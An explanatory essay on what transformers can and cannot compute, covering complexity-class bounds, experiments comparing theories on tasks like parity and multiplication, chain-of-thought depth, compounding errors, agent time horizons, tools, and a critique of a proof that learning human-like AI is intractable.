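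Most of the problems that people cite as examples, however, have not been proved to be outside TC0. The usual argument relies on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. One such problem is to work out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of rearrangements. Barrington proved in 1989 that this is as hard as any problem in NC1. If the conjecture is true, no transformer can solve it in a single pass for lists of every length. If it is false, TC0 circuits can track the cups, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not rule out a transformer doing the same. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

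Changing the assumptions about precision can reverse the results for parity and majority. London and Kanade showed that a soft-attention transformer with a constant number of bits, rounding after every operation, can compute only functions in AC0. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved the same upper bound for hard attention.

| Type of attention | Numerical precision | Ceiling | Parity and majority at every length |
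|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Unlimited | AC0 | Impossible |
| Soft | Constant number of bits | AC0 | Impossible |
| Soft | Grows with the logarithm of length | TC0 | Not ruled out |

A transformer may be unable to do a task that the TC0 result does not rule out, because TC0 is only an upper limit. Theorists have found problems in TC0 that certain kinds of transformer cannot solve.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

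Since theories with different assumptions disagree about which tasks are hard, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of them with experiments. They worked out which of 19 tasks each theory predicts to be easy, meaning that one transformer of fixed size should handle inputs of every size. Where nobody had yet applied a theory to a task, they proved new results. The tasks included majority, parity, looking up an item by its position, binary addition, matching brackets, k-hop induction and finding paths through networks of points.

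The researchers ran three kinds of experiment.

1. They trained small four-layer transformers on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size.
2. They tested length generalisation by training on sizes up to 32 and testing on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, the method of marking each token's position.
3. They gave the tasks to five commercial or public language models with reasoning switched off, at sizes up to 128. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

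A task counted as easy only if at least one model still solved it at the largest size. For most tasks, solving it meant closing at least 90 per cent of the gap between chance and a perfect score, or getting at least 95 per cent correct on a yes-or-no task.

The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory's prediction matched the result. The last row gives the same number for a rule that predicts every task is hard.

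| Theory | What it is based on | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier tokens only | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Fixed-depth circuits | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | Fixed-depth circuits with threshold gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that gather information only by counting earlier tokens | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
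| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in a fixed number of rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | How much information has to pass from earlier text to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | How many single-bit changes would reverse the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| *Every task is hard* | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP had the most matches in all three experiments. But the language models solved only two kinds of task at the largest size, checking whether a symbol occurs and checking whether a connection is on a list. On the 17 tasks for language models, even C-RASP did worse than simply labeling every task hard. Altabaa and colleagues report that predictions of "hard" came true much more often than predictions of "easy". This is partly because most tasks turned out to be hard.

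The cases where theory and experiment disagree are more informative than the totals. Hard-attention theories imply that transformers cannot compute majority, but small transformers learned it and still solved it on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training. C-RASP implies that looking up what followed the last occurrence of a symbol is hard, because its programs cannot choose where to look based on content. Induction heads perform this lookup, and small transformers learned it too. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that for a certain retrieval task with m-bit keys, the size of a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵐ/m, while a single soft-attention head needs a width proportional only to m.

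### Parity: the right prediction for the wrong reason

Four of the seven theories (Star-free, AC0, C-RASP and Sensitivity) correctly predicted that transformers would fail at parity. The first three predict this because no single set of weights computes parity for inputs of every length. The experiment suggests a different cause, because even with 8-bit inputs and 65,536 training examples, the networks got only 50 to 59 per cent of a sample of their training examples right, and guessing would get 50 per cent.

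There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each network was trained on every string about 2,000 times on average. Eight threshold units and an output unit are enough to compute the parity of 8 bits, and a much larger network could store all 256 answers. Weights that solve the task at this size therefore exist, but training didn't find them.

The sensitivity theory, proposed by Hahn and Rofin in 2024, is the only one of the seven that deals with learning. Sensitivity is the number of bits in a typical input that would each reverse the answer if flipped alone. In parity, all n bits would. In majority, the average is only about √n, because a single vote rarely decides the result. Hahn and Rofin showed that when sensitivity grows in proportion to n, the weights that solve the task are isolated, meaning that even small changes to them make the loss much worse. Gradual training therefore has little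 to guide it toward those weights. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar obstacle in their odd-or-even task, where attending to most of the right bits was no better than attending to none.

Other failures also depended on training. Small transformers could not learn to check whether a connection was on a list when they were trained with feedback only on the final answer. After Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave feedback on each item, networks of nearly every size learned the task. On another task, matching a single type of bracket, only one of 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding succeeded at eight times its training length, and only with one of five random seeds. A researcher who had tried a few standard designs would have reported that transformers can't do this task.

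The language models failed at large sizes on majority and on looking up an item by its position. Small transformers had learned both tasks, so these failures can't be limits of the transformer architecture in general. They might reflect the models' tokenisers or training.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most versions of the tasks up to the largest size. The exceptions were matching brackets, binary addition and one lookup task. Altabaa and colleagues think the complicated answer format probably caused the bracket failures, and in binary addition the model sometimes ran out of tokens. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so it was already more than a year old. Its success doesn't contradict the theorems, which cover only a single pass.

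### Multiplication

Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that multiplying two long numbers is in TC0. A circuit can multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other at the same time, and threshold gates can add up the results in a fixed number of layers. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't rule out a transformer multiplying long numbers in a single pass.

Dziri and colleagues (2023) nevertheless found that language models did badly on multiplication and other problems with many steps, and that their accuracy fell steeply as the number of steps grew. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing a network that failed with an identical one that succeeded.

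Both had two layers with four attention heads each, and the researchers trained both to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer from right to left, one digit per pass. If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, each digit cₖ of the answer follows from

sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = the last digit of tₖ

rₖ = the rest of tₖ, which carries over to the next column

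For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The third gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle columns are the hardest, because they combine the most products and depend on the carries from all the columns before them.

After ordinary training, the network got less than 1 per cent of the answers completely right, although about 81 per cent of its digits were correct. It soon learned the first two digits it wrote and the last one, and eventually the third, but never learned the other four. A network with 12 layers stopped improving at the same point.

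The successful network had the same two layers but learned from worked solutions. The researchers removed a few more tokens of the working at each stage of training, until only the question and answer remained. With this method, called implicit chain of thought, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy with no written working. In the first layer, heads attended to one digit from each number and stored information about their product at various positions in the text. The second layer collected the products needed for the next digit. The network also represented digits by waves of different frequencies, much like the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

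Bai and colleagues then tested whether a smaller hint would be enough. They trained another two-layer network without worked solutions but added a second task, predicting the running total tₖ from the output of two attention heads. This network reached 99 per cent accuracy. The added task was the only major difference, so the original network had failed to learn something that its architecture could represent at this length.

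Bai and colleagues write that making the network larger does not help, but their own evidence comes from a single 12-layer model. They also cite a study in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached 95 per cent accuracy, far above 1 per cent. In other work on five-digit numbers, Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy from 0 to 99.9 per cent by reversing the order of the answer's digits, adding layers and choosing the training examples more carefully.

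Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to combine digits that are far apart in the text. Zichao Wei, who was not involved in the 2022 charts, disputes this explanation in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), arguing that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. He laid out two binary numbers as a grid, with the product of each pair of bits in its own cell, and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network learned from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no errors in tests on random numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

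The grid shows that multiplication can be broken into local steps, but it already contains every product of two bits before the network starts. Wei also trained the network on correct examples of each single update. The network had to run about 4,100 times to multiply 4,096-bit numbers. It avoids having to connect distant bits directly by taking more steps as the input grows, which a transformer can't do in a single pass.

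By 2026, researchers could train small transformers to multiply numbers of a fixed length almost perfectly, but had not solved length generalisation. According to Wei, the best earlier methods worked only on numbers up to two or three times as long as those in training. Bai and colleagues point out that a commercial chatbot may be using a calculator, which makes its correct answers hard to interpret.

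### Theorems about unlimited length and inputs of ordinary length

Hahn's theorems and the TC0 bound are asymptotic, meaning they describe how a fixed network behaves as its input grows without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. For any maximum length, a sufficiently large network could store the answer to every possible input, so such theorems can't show that a task is impossible for transformers on inputs of limited length.

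A soft-attention transformer that stores each number in a constant number of bits can compute only functions in AC0. Majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half the bits in a string are 1s, is not in AC0, so no such transformer can solve it at every length. But a network could still solve it for long strings by computing the share of 1s and comparing it with a half. Changing one of n bits changes the share by 1/n, and a number with 16 binary places can register a difference of 1/65,536, so this network could be correct even on the most evenly split strings up to about 65,000 bits. The theorem is true of real hardware, but it wouldn't affect any test that Altabaa and colleagues ran.

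A theorem about ordinary inputs has to contain actual quantities. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derived one by counting. If a model always picks the most probable token, it produces one output for each prompt that it can tell apart from the others. Suppose that the prompt consists of m vectors of d numbers each, that all the numbers lie between −r and r, and that the network can't distinguish differences smaller than ε. The number of distinguishable prompts, and therefore of outputs, is at most

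(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ texts of length n. The model therefore cannot produce all of them once

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

For example, if d = 1,000, 2r/ε = 1,000 and V = 50,000, the limit is about 640 output tokens for each vector in the prompt. Beyond the limit, the share of texts the model can produce shrinks by a factor of V with every extra token.

Meyer and colleagues tested this by "cramming". They froze a model's weights and searched for between one and five prompt vectors that would make it output a chosen text exactly. This almost always worked up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors. The simplest version of the formula overestimated the growth by a factor of 8 to 20, depending on the model. Correcting for the parts of the range that models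 actually use, and for some tokens taking up much more of it than others, reduced the factor to between 5 and 11. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide, though slightly less accurate than the "factor less than 10" in the paper's summary.

However, these prompts are vectors of freely chosen numbers, which carry far more information than words do. For ordinary prompts, a simpler count gives a tighter limit. A deterministic program gives one output per prompt, and there are only Vᵐ prompts of m tokens, so no such program, transformer or not, can produce every text longer than m tokens from them. This limit doesn't prevent a transformer from copying a text, because the text is in the prompt.

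Meyer and colleagues also claim a limit that holds for prompts of any length. It assumes that a transformer can't distinguish two prompts, however long, if their tokens have nearly the same overall distribution. They acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption, and offer a weaker one that could replace it. Under the original assumption, most texts are out of reach once they are longer than about

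(1 + 4r/ε)^d × ln(e + e(2r/ε)^q) / ln V

where q, which is at least 1, depends on how one measures the difference between distributions. Even for a tiny model with d = 100 and a very coarse precision of 4r/ε = 10, this comes to more than 10¹⁰³ tokens.

To illustrate this limit, Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent at first, then collapsed at a length that differed between models. They conclude that every transformer has such a limit, regardless of prompt length. But a limit of 10¹⁰³ tokens cannot explain failures on strings that fit in a model's ordinary context. A failure of length generalisation is a more likely explanation, because the fine-tuning used only short strings.

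## Do those limits hold when a model reasons step by step or uses tools?

The theorems about a single pass apply only when the number of consecutive computations stays fixed as the input grows. A chain of thought removes that condition, because the model runs another pass for each token it writes. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, including many it had failed when it had to answer at once. A model is still limited by how long a chain the task requires and how reliably it can follow that chain.

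### Why writing a step adds depth

In a transformer with 100 layers, a result computed in layer 60 can influence only layers 61 to 100, at the same or later positions. But if the model writes the result as a token and reads it back, the result enters at the first layer and can influence all 100. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers can therefore perform about 100,000 layers of computation in a row. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth to zero.

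Parity is a simple example. To find out whether 1101 contains an odd number of 1s, the model writes a running total p, which is 1 for odd and 0 for even. At each bit it computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the previous total and the new bit:

p₁ = 1

p₂ = 1 XOR 1 = 0

p₃ = 0 XOR 0 = 0

p₄ = 0 XOR 1 = 1

The last total is 1, so the count is odd. The parity of a long string is very hard for a transformer to learn to compute in a single pass, but each of these steps is a two-input exclusive-or, which three threshold units can compute.

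Written steps also make parity easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed a version in which only some of the bits count and a one-layer transformer has to learn which. They proved that gradient-based training needs many iterations if the model gets feedback only on its final answer. If the model also gets feedback on the intermediate parities, and starts each step from the correct previous ones, one update is enough. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar contrast for parity over all the bits.

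In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. Models that wrote every running total, or every second or third one, succeeded, but models that left larger gaps failed. Writing a row of dots instead of totals helped much less, even when the row was much longer than the input. The dots give the model extra passes but carry no results back to the first layer.

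Worked steps also give a network more information during training, and this, rather than depth, might explain the improvement. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks to track five objects through a long list of rearrangements. They gave some networks the intermediate results as extra training targets but did not let them write those results down before answering. These did worse than the networks that wrote their steps, especially when the networks had few layers. Networks with neither aid mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each input length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill carries over to longer lists.

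### How much a given number of steps adds

Theorists describe the length of a chain by how it grows with the length n of the input.

| Number of written steps | What some transformer can then do |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Nothing beyond TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the five objects |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
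| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic chain is very short, about 20 steps for an input of a million tokens, and Li and colleagues explain why it adds so little. Ten steps that each write a 0 or a 1 can produce only 1,024 chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every step follows from the one before. When the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length n, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of n, and the circuit stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved a looser upper bound in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and they knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

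Merrill and Sabharwal also proved the table's results for longer chains. With n steps for an input of n tokens, a transformer can write down the state of a finite-state machine after each input token. It still cannot solve problems that take much more than n² computing time. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times is probably impractical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² steps is a million tokens of reasoning.

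Li and colleagues showed that T reasoning steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Each token the model writes is the output of one gate. The signal that marks the token's position specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it needs. Attention retrieves those values, and the rest of the network combines them. This works even when each value inside the network is stored with a constant number of bits.

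The two constructions differ from real models in different ways. Li and colleagues need a different network for every input length because they store the circuit in the position signals. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths, but its numerical precision has to grow with the logarithm of the text's total length. They also assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step.

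### What "Turing-complete" assumes

A Turing machine has a finite set of rules and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that transformers can imitate any such machine. The network in the proof keeps a record of every step so far and works out what it needs from that record, without storing the tape.

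1. From the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the network computes the next state, the symbol to write and the direction of movement.
2. It adds up all past movements to find where the head is now.
3. It looks for the last time the head was in that place and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The network has only four layers, and for a machine with Q states and S symbols its vectors have 2Q + 4S + 11 numbers, which is 43 for ten states and three symbols. But it uses hard attention and numbers with unlimited precision. Pérez and colleagues point out that with fixed precision their transformer is no longer Turing-complete. It would have only finitely many ways to mark a position, so distant positions would eventually look the same.

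Later results need much less precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a proof by Jiang and colleagues that ordinary soft attention is enough if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

The assumption about memory is harder to meet. A Turing machine never runs out of tape, but a language model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. Within a fixed window, a model can't run every computation, however precise its numbers are. Laptops also have finite memory and can still run algorithms, so the practical question is whether a particular task fits within the model's limit.

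A Turing-complete model also can't do everything. No Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a transformer with unlimited steps can't either. The proofs also concern what a transformer can compute in principle, not what it can learn through training. That includes a result by Qiu and colleagues, described by Yuan and colleagues, that one fixed transformer can run any program given the right prompt.

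### How many steps a task needs

A model limited to a short chain of thought will fail at a task that needs a long one. Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds on chain length for models with hard attention. For parity, the chain has to grow in proportion to the input, so no method can use a chain shorter than the running total's by more than a constant factor. Their proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend only to those. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token the model writes, including the answer, while many input bits are still free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some input. Multiplication, finding a median and finding a path through a network of points also need chains that grow at least linearly with the input.

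Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (*Reasoning About Reasoning*, 2026) proved linear lower bounds using a different simplification, BAPO, which is one of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared. BAPO splits the text in two at any point and lets only a fixed amount of information pass from the first part to the second for each new token. In the majority task, the first 1,000 bits can contain from 0 to 1,000 ones, and the answer may depend on the exact number. A three-bit summary has only eight possible values, so many different counts would share the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues extended this argument to every token of a chain and concluded that the number of steps needed for majority grows at least linearly with the length of the input.

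To compute parity, however, a model needs only one bit of information about the first part of the input, so parity requires no written steps in Tomlinson and colleagues' model. In Amiri and colleagues' model, the number of steps it requires grows linearly with the length of the input. Small transformers with ordinary soft attention have learned majority without writing any intermediate steps. These lower bounds were proved for simplified models, and we can't apply them to a commercial model without evidence that it has the same bottleneck.

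Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input on three tasks (majority, number matching and path-finding). Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance fell substantially when the researchers limited the tokens too tightly. This fits the theory, but it shows only how these models solved the tasks, and a differently trained model might need fewer tokens.

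Some difficult tasks need only short chains. For example, when each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, the number of steps depends on how many entries must be followed, not on the length of the list. NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, are at the other extreme. Tomlinson and colleagues note that no chain of polynomial length can solve these in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The same limit applies to every computer program.

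### Reasoning for longer than in training

A model that learned from short chains of reasoning may not be able to continue long ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this using C-RASP, the counting-based theory that made the best predictions in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison. They proved that if the vocabulary is fixed and every step of the chain is expressible in C-RASP, the whole chain can solve only problems in TC0. Written steps therefore lose their extra power if the model must also be guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs. The guarantee comes from an idealised account of training, so the theorem doesn't rule out a real model generalising without it.

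Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that cause the problem: copying long strings that contain repetitions, and finding the most recent of several values. Their fix is to change what the model writes.

- Each position gets its own label, which they call a signpost token. The model can then refer to a place by name instead of counting its way there.
- The model records changes instead of values. Suppose that a memory cell starts at 0 and the record shows 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now contain 1. The model can work this out by counting, without having to find the latest entry.

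A transformer can provably learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length if its supply of labels grows with the problem, again under idealised training. Its chain of thought is at most a constant factor longer than the machine's own computation. Real models have finite vocabularies, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a finite context window needs only finitely many labels.

The same idea improves the running total for parity. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd": one word for a count of zero and another for each 1 in the input. It stops when it has written more words than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. It never has to look up a particular bit. In Kraus and colleagues' experiments, small transformers trained on lengths up to 30 succeeded at length 60 with this format and failed with a standard chain. On the five-object problem, signposts alone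 worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. These figures come from the three best training runs for each format, so typical runs may do worse.

### Do errors compound?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models have a flaw that longer answers make worse. Suppose that each step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that errors are independent. The probability that an answer of n steps is correct is then

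(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of getting every step right is about 37 per cent over 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent over 1,000. LeCun concluded that models which produce text one token at a time can't be fixed without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can never correct a wrong step. A model can write that 17 × 6 is 112, check it by adding 60 and 42, and replace it with 102. If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.1 per cent. A second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors lowers it to 0.01 per cent.

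| Errors left per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no correction) | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% (nine in ten caught) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% (a second, independent check) | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The decline is still exponential with correction, but each added check per step lets the model manage a task ten times as long, so the number of checks per step only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. This result depends on the checks being independent. A model that misread the question is likely to misread it again when it checks, so a second check may catch nothing.

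LeCun's formula also doesn't specify how large e is. If a model's 1,000-token answers are correct nine times in ten, the formula implies an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per token, and a better model can have a lower one. The formula would support an impossibility claim only if LeCun also gave a reason why e can't fall below some level.

Yuan and colleagues give a different version of the argument, in which small inaccuracies grow instead of whole steps going wrong. If each step can magnify an error ε by a factor L, the error after k steps may be as large as Lᵏε. With L = 2, an error of one in a million could exceed 1 after 20 steps. This is only an upper limit, and the argument fits a chain of thought poorly, because when a model writes "7", it discards any small inaccuracy in the numbers that led to the 7, and the next step starts from an exact value.

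### Evidence from long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how long models can keep carrying out a simple procedure. Each model was given a list of words with a number for each, and had to look up words and keep a running sum, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the earlier text contained their own mistakes. These errors are not independent, and they make long tasks harder than LeCun's formula predicts. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

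A model can also complete more tasks when its errors are not independent. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1 per cent, as in LeCun's example, but it completes 57 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent, and 50 per cent of 1,000-step tasks instead of almost none.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar formula to realistic work in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems mainly on software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR reports a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and a shorter 80 per cent horizon. Ord proposed that a model has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute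 of the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32H, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. The table compares this prediction with the values that METR published when it first tested three models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
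|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All three ratios are below 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.5, a constant hazard would predict 94 per cent success on 27-minute tasks, but the measured rate was 80 per cent. The models were less reliable on short tasks than the formula predicts, and their success then declined more slowly as tasks got longer. A mixture of tasks that do and don't suit a model would produce this pattern. However, the estimates are uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20, and METR has since re-estimated its horizons with a revised set of tasks.

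Even if the hazard is constant for each model, it has fallen quickly from one model to the next. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. We therefore can't tell how much further the horizon extends, or whether the decline in success follows the same pattern beyond 16 hours.

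### What tools change

Tools relax several of these limits. A file that a model can read and write gives it memory outside the context window. Merrill and Sabharwal mention an earlier proof by Schuurmans that a transformer with external memory is Turing-complete. The model only has to apply a Turing machine's finite set of rules, while the file serves as the tape.

Tools also affect how errors build up. A model that carries out 1,000 steps itself, with 99 per cent accuracy on each, will almost certainly fail. If it can write a correct program for the same job 95 per cent of the time, and a computer runs the program without error, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. (Part of the dispute over tests with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle is about whether a model should have to write out every move.)

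A success with tools refutes a claim only if the claim covers systems that use tools. "No AI system will be able to multiply 50-digit numbers" is false if a model can do it by calling a calculator. The claim "A transformer can't learn to multiply 50-digit numbers in a single pass" would still stand, because the calculator did the multiplication. A critic who makes the first claim and then responds to the model's success by saying that tools don't count has changed the claim.

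When a model succeeds by using a tool, what the success shows about the model depends on how much of the method the model supplied. If it writes its own program to count the letters in a word, the computer does the counting, but the success is evidence that the model can express a correct procedure. If the developers wrote a special letter-counting tool and the model only had to call it, the success shows little more than that the model recognised the question. Researchers can estimate the model's contribution by giving the same tools to a weaker model or a simple script and checking whether it can still do the task.

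The product with its tools is usually the system that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on it or worry about it. A company that wants its accounts added up doesn't care which component does the adding. Testing what training can build into a network's weights requires switching the tools off, and the result then applies only to the network without them.

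## Is there a proof that learning from data must fall short?

The theorems about single passes and chains of thought apply only to transformers. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a much wider limit, which covers every machine that learns from examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they write that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour could exist, but they claim that nobody could find such a program from data in a realistic amount of time.

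### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The argument starts with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has ideal conditions for it. Dr. Ingenia can collect samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The samples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

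Van Rooij and colleagues then state the problem formally. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The samples come from a probability distribution D, and the program that Dr. Ingenia is looking for can be at most K bits long. The learning method succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), it finds a program A for which

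Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score for choosing behaviours at random. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The score needed to pass can therefore be barely above chance. If a quarter of behaviours are human-like, situations are 100 bits long and ε(n) = 1/n², a program passes if it is right 25.01 per cent of the time.

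The proof shows that a fast method for this problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Although the two cases are very different, failing to find a good program doesn't show that none exists.

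With Dr. Ingenia's learning method, the task would be easy:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give the samples to the method.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

A learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem if, whenever a perfect program exists, it almost certainly finds a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of tries. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one. A fast learning method would therefore quickly solve an intractable problem, so no fast learning method exists. As Guerzhoy notes, arguments of this kind depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

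Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will fail rigorous tests. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, because these must also work in an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build and join all the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

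### Which distribution does the proof cover?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a reply published in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, objects to step 1. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means human-like or human-level AI. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could therefore learn human behaviour perfectly and still fail on those strings.

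Van Rooij and colleagues use D for both kinds of data. In the main text, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their appendix the learning method has to work for any D. The theorem is correct if D can be anything, but it then shows only that some functions are easy to compute and impossible to learn efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A proof for the distribution of human behaviour would be important, but they haven't given one.

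Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also apply to tasks that are known to be learnable. Nothing in it depends on the data being about people, so "AGI" could be replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks have done that successfully since 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is a trivial task.

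The underlying mistake is to apply a worst-case result to a particular case. Guerzhoy's analogy is SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. SAT is NP-complete, so no fast method solves every SAT puzzle unless P = NP. But a fast method exists for puzzles whose conditions each involve only two variables. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard therefore requires examining that puzzle.

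One possible defence is that D isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy says van Rooij and colleagues imply that this restriction is significant, but he replies that it excludes far too little. For instance, it allows labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples. No one has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

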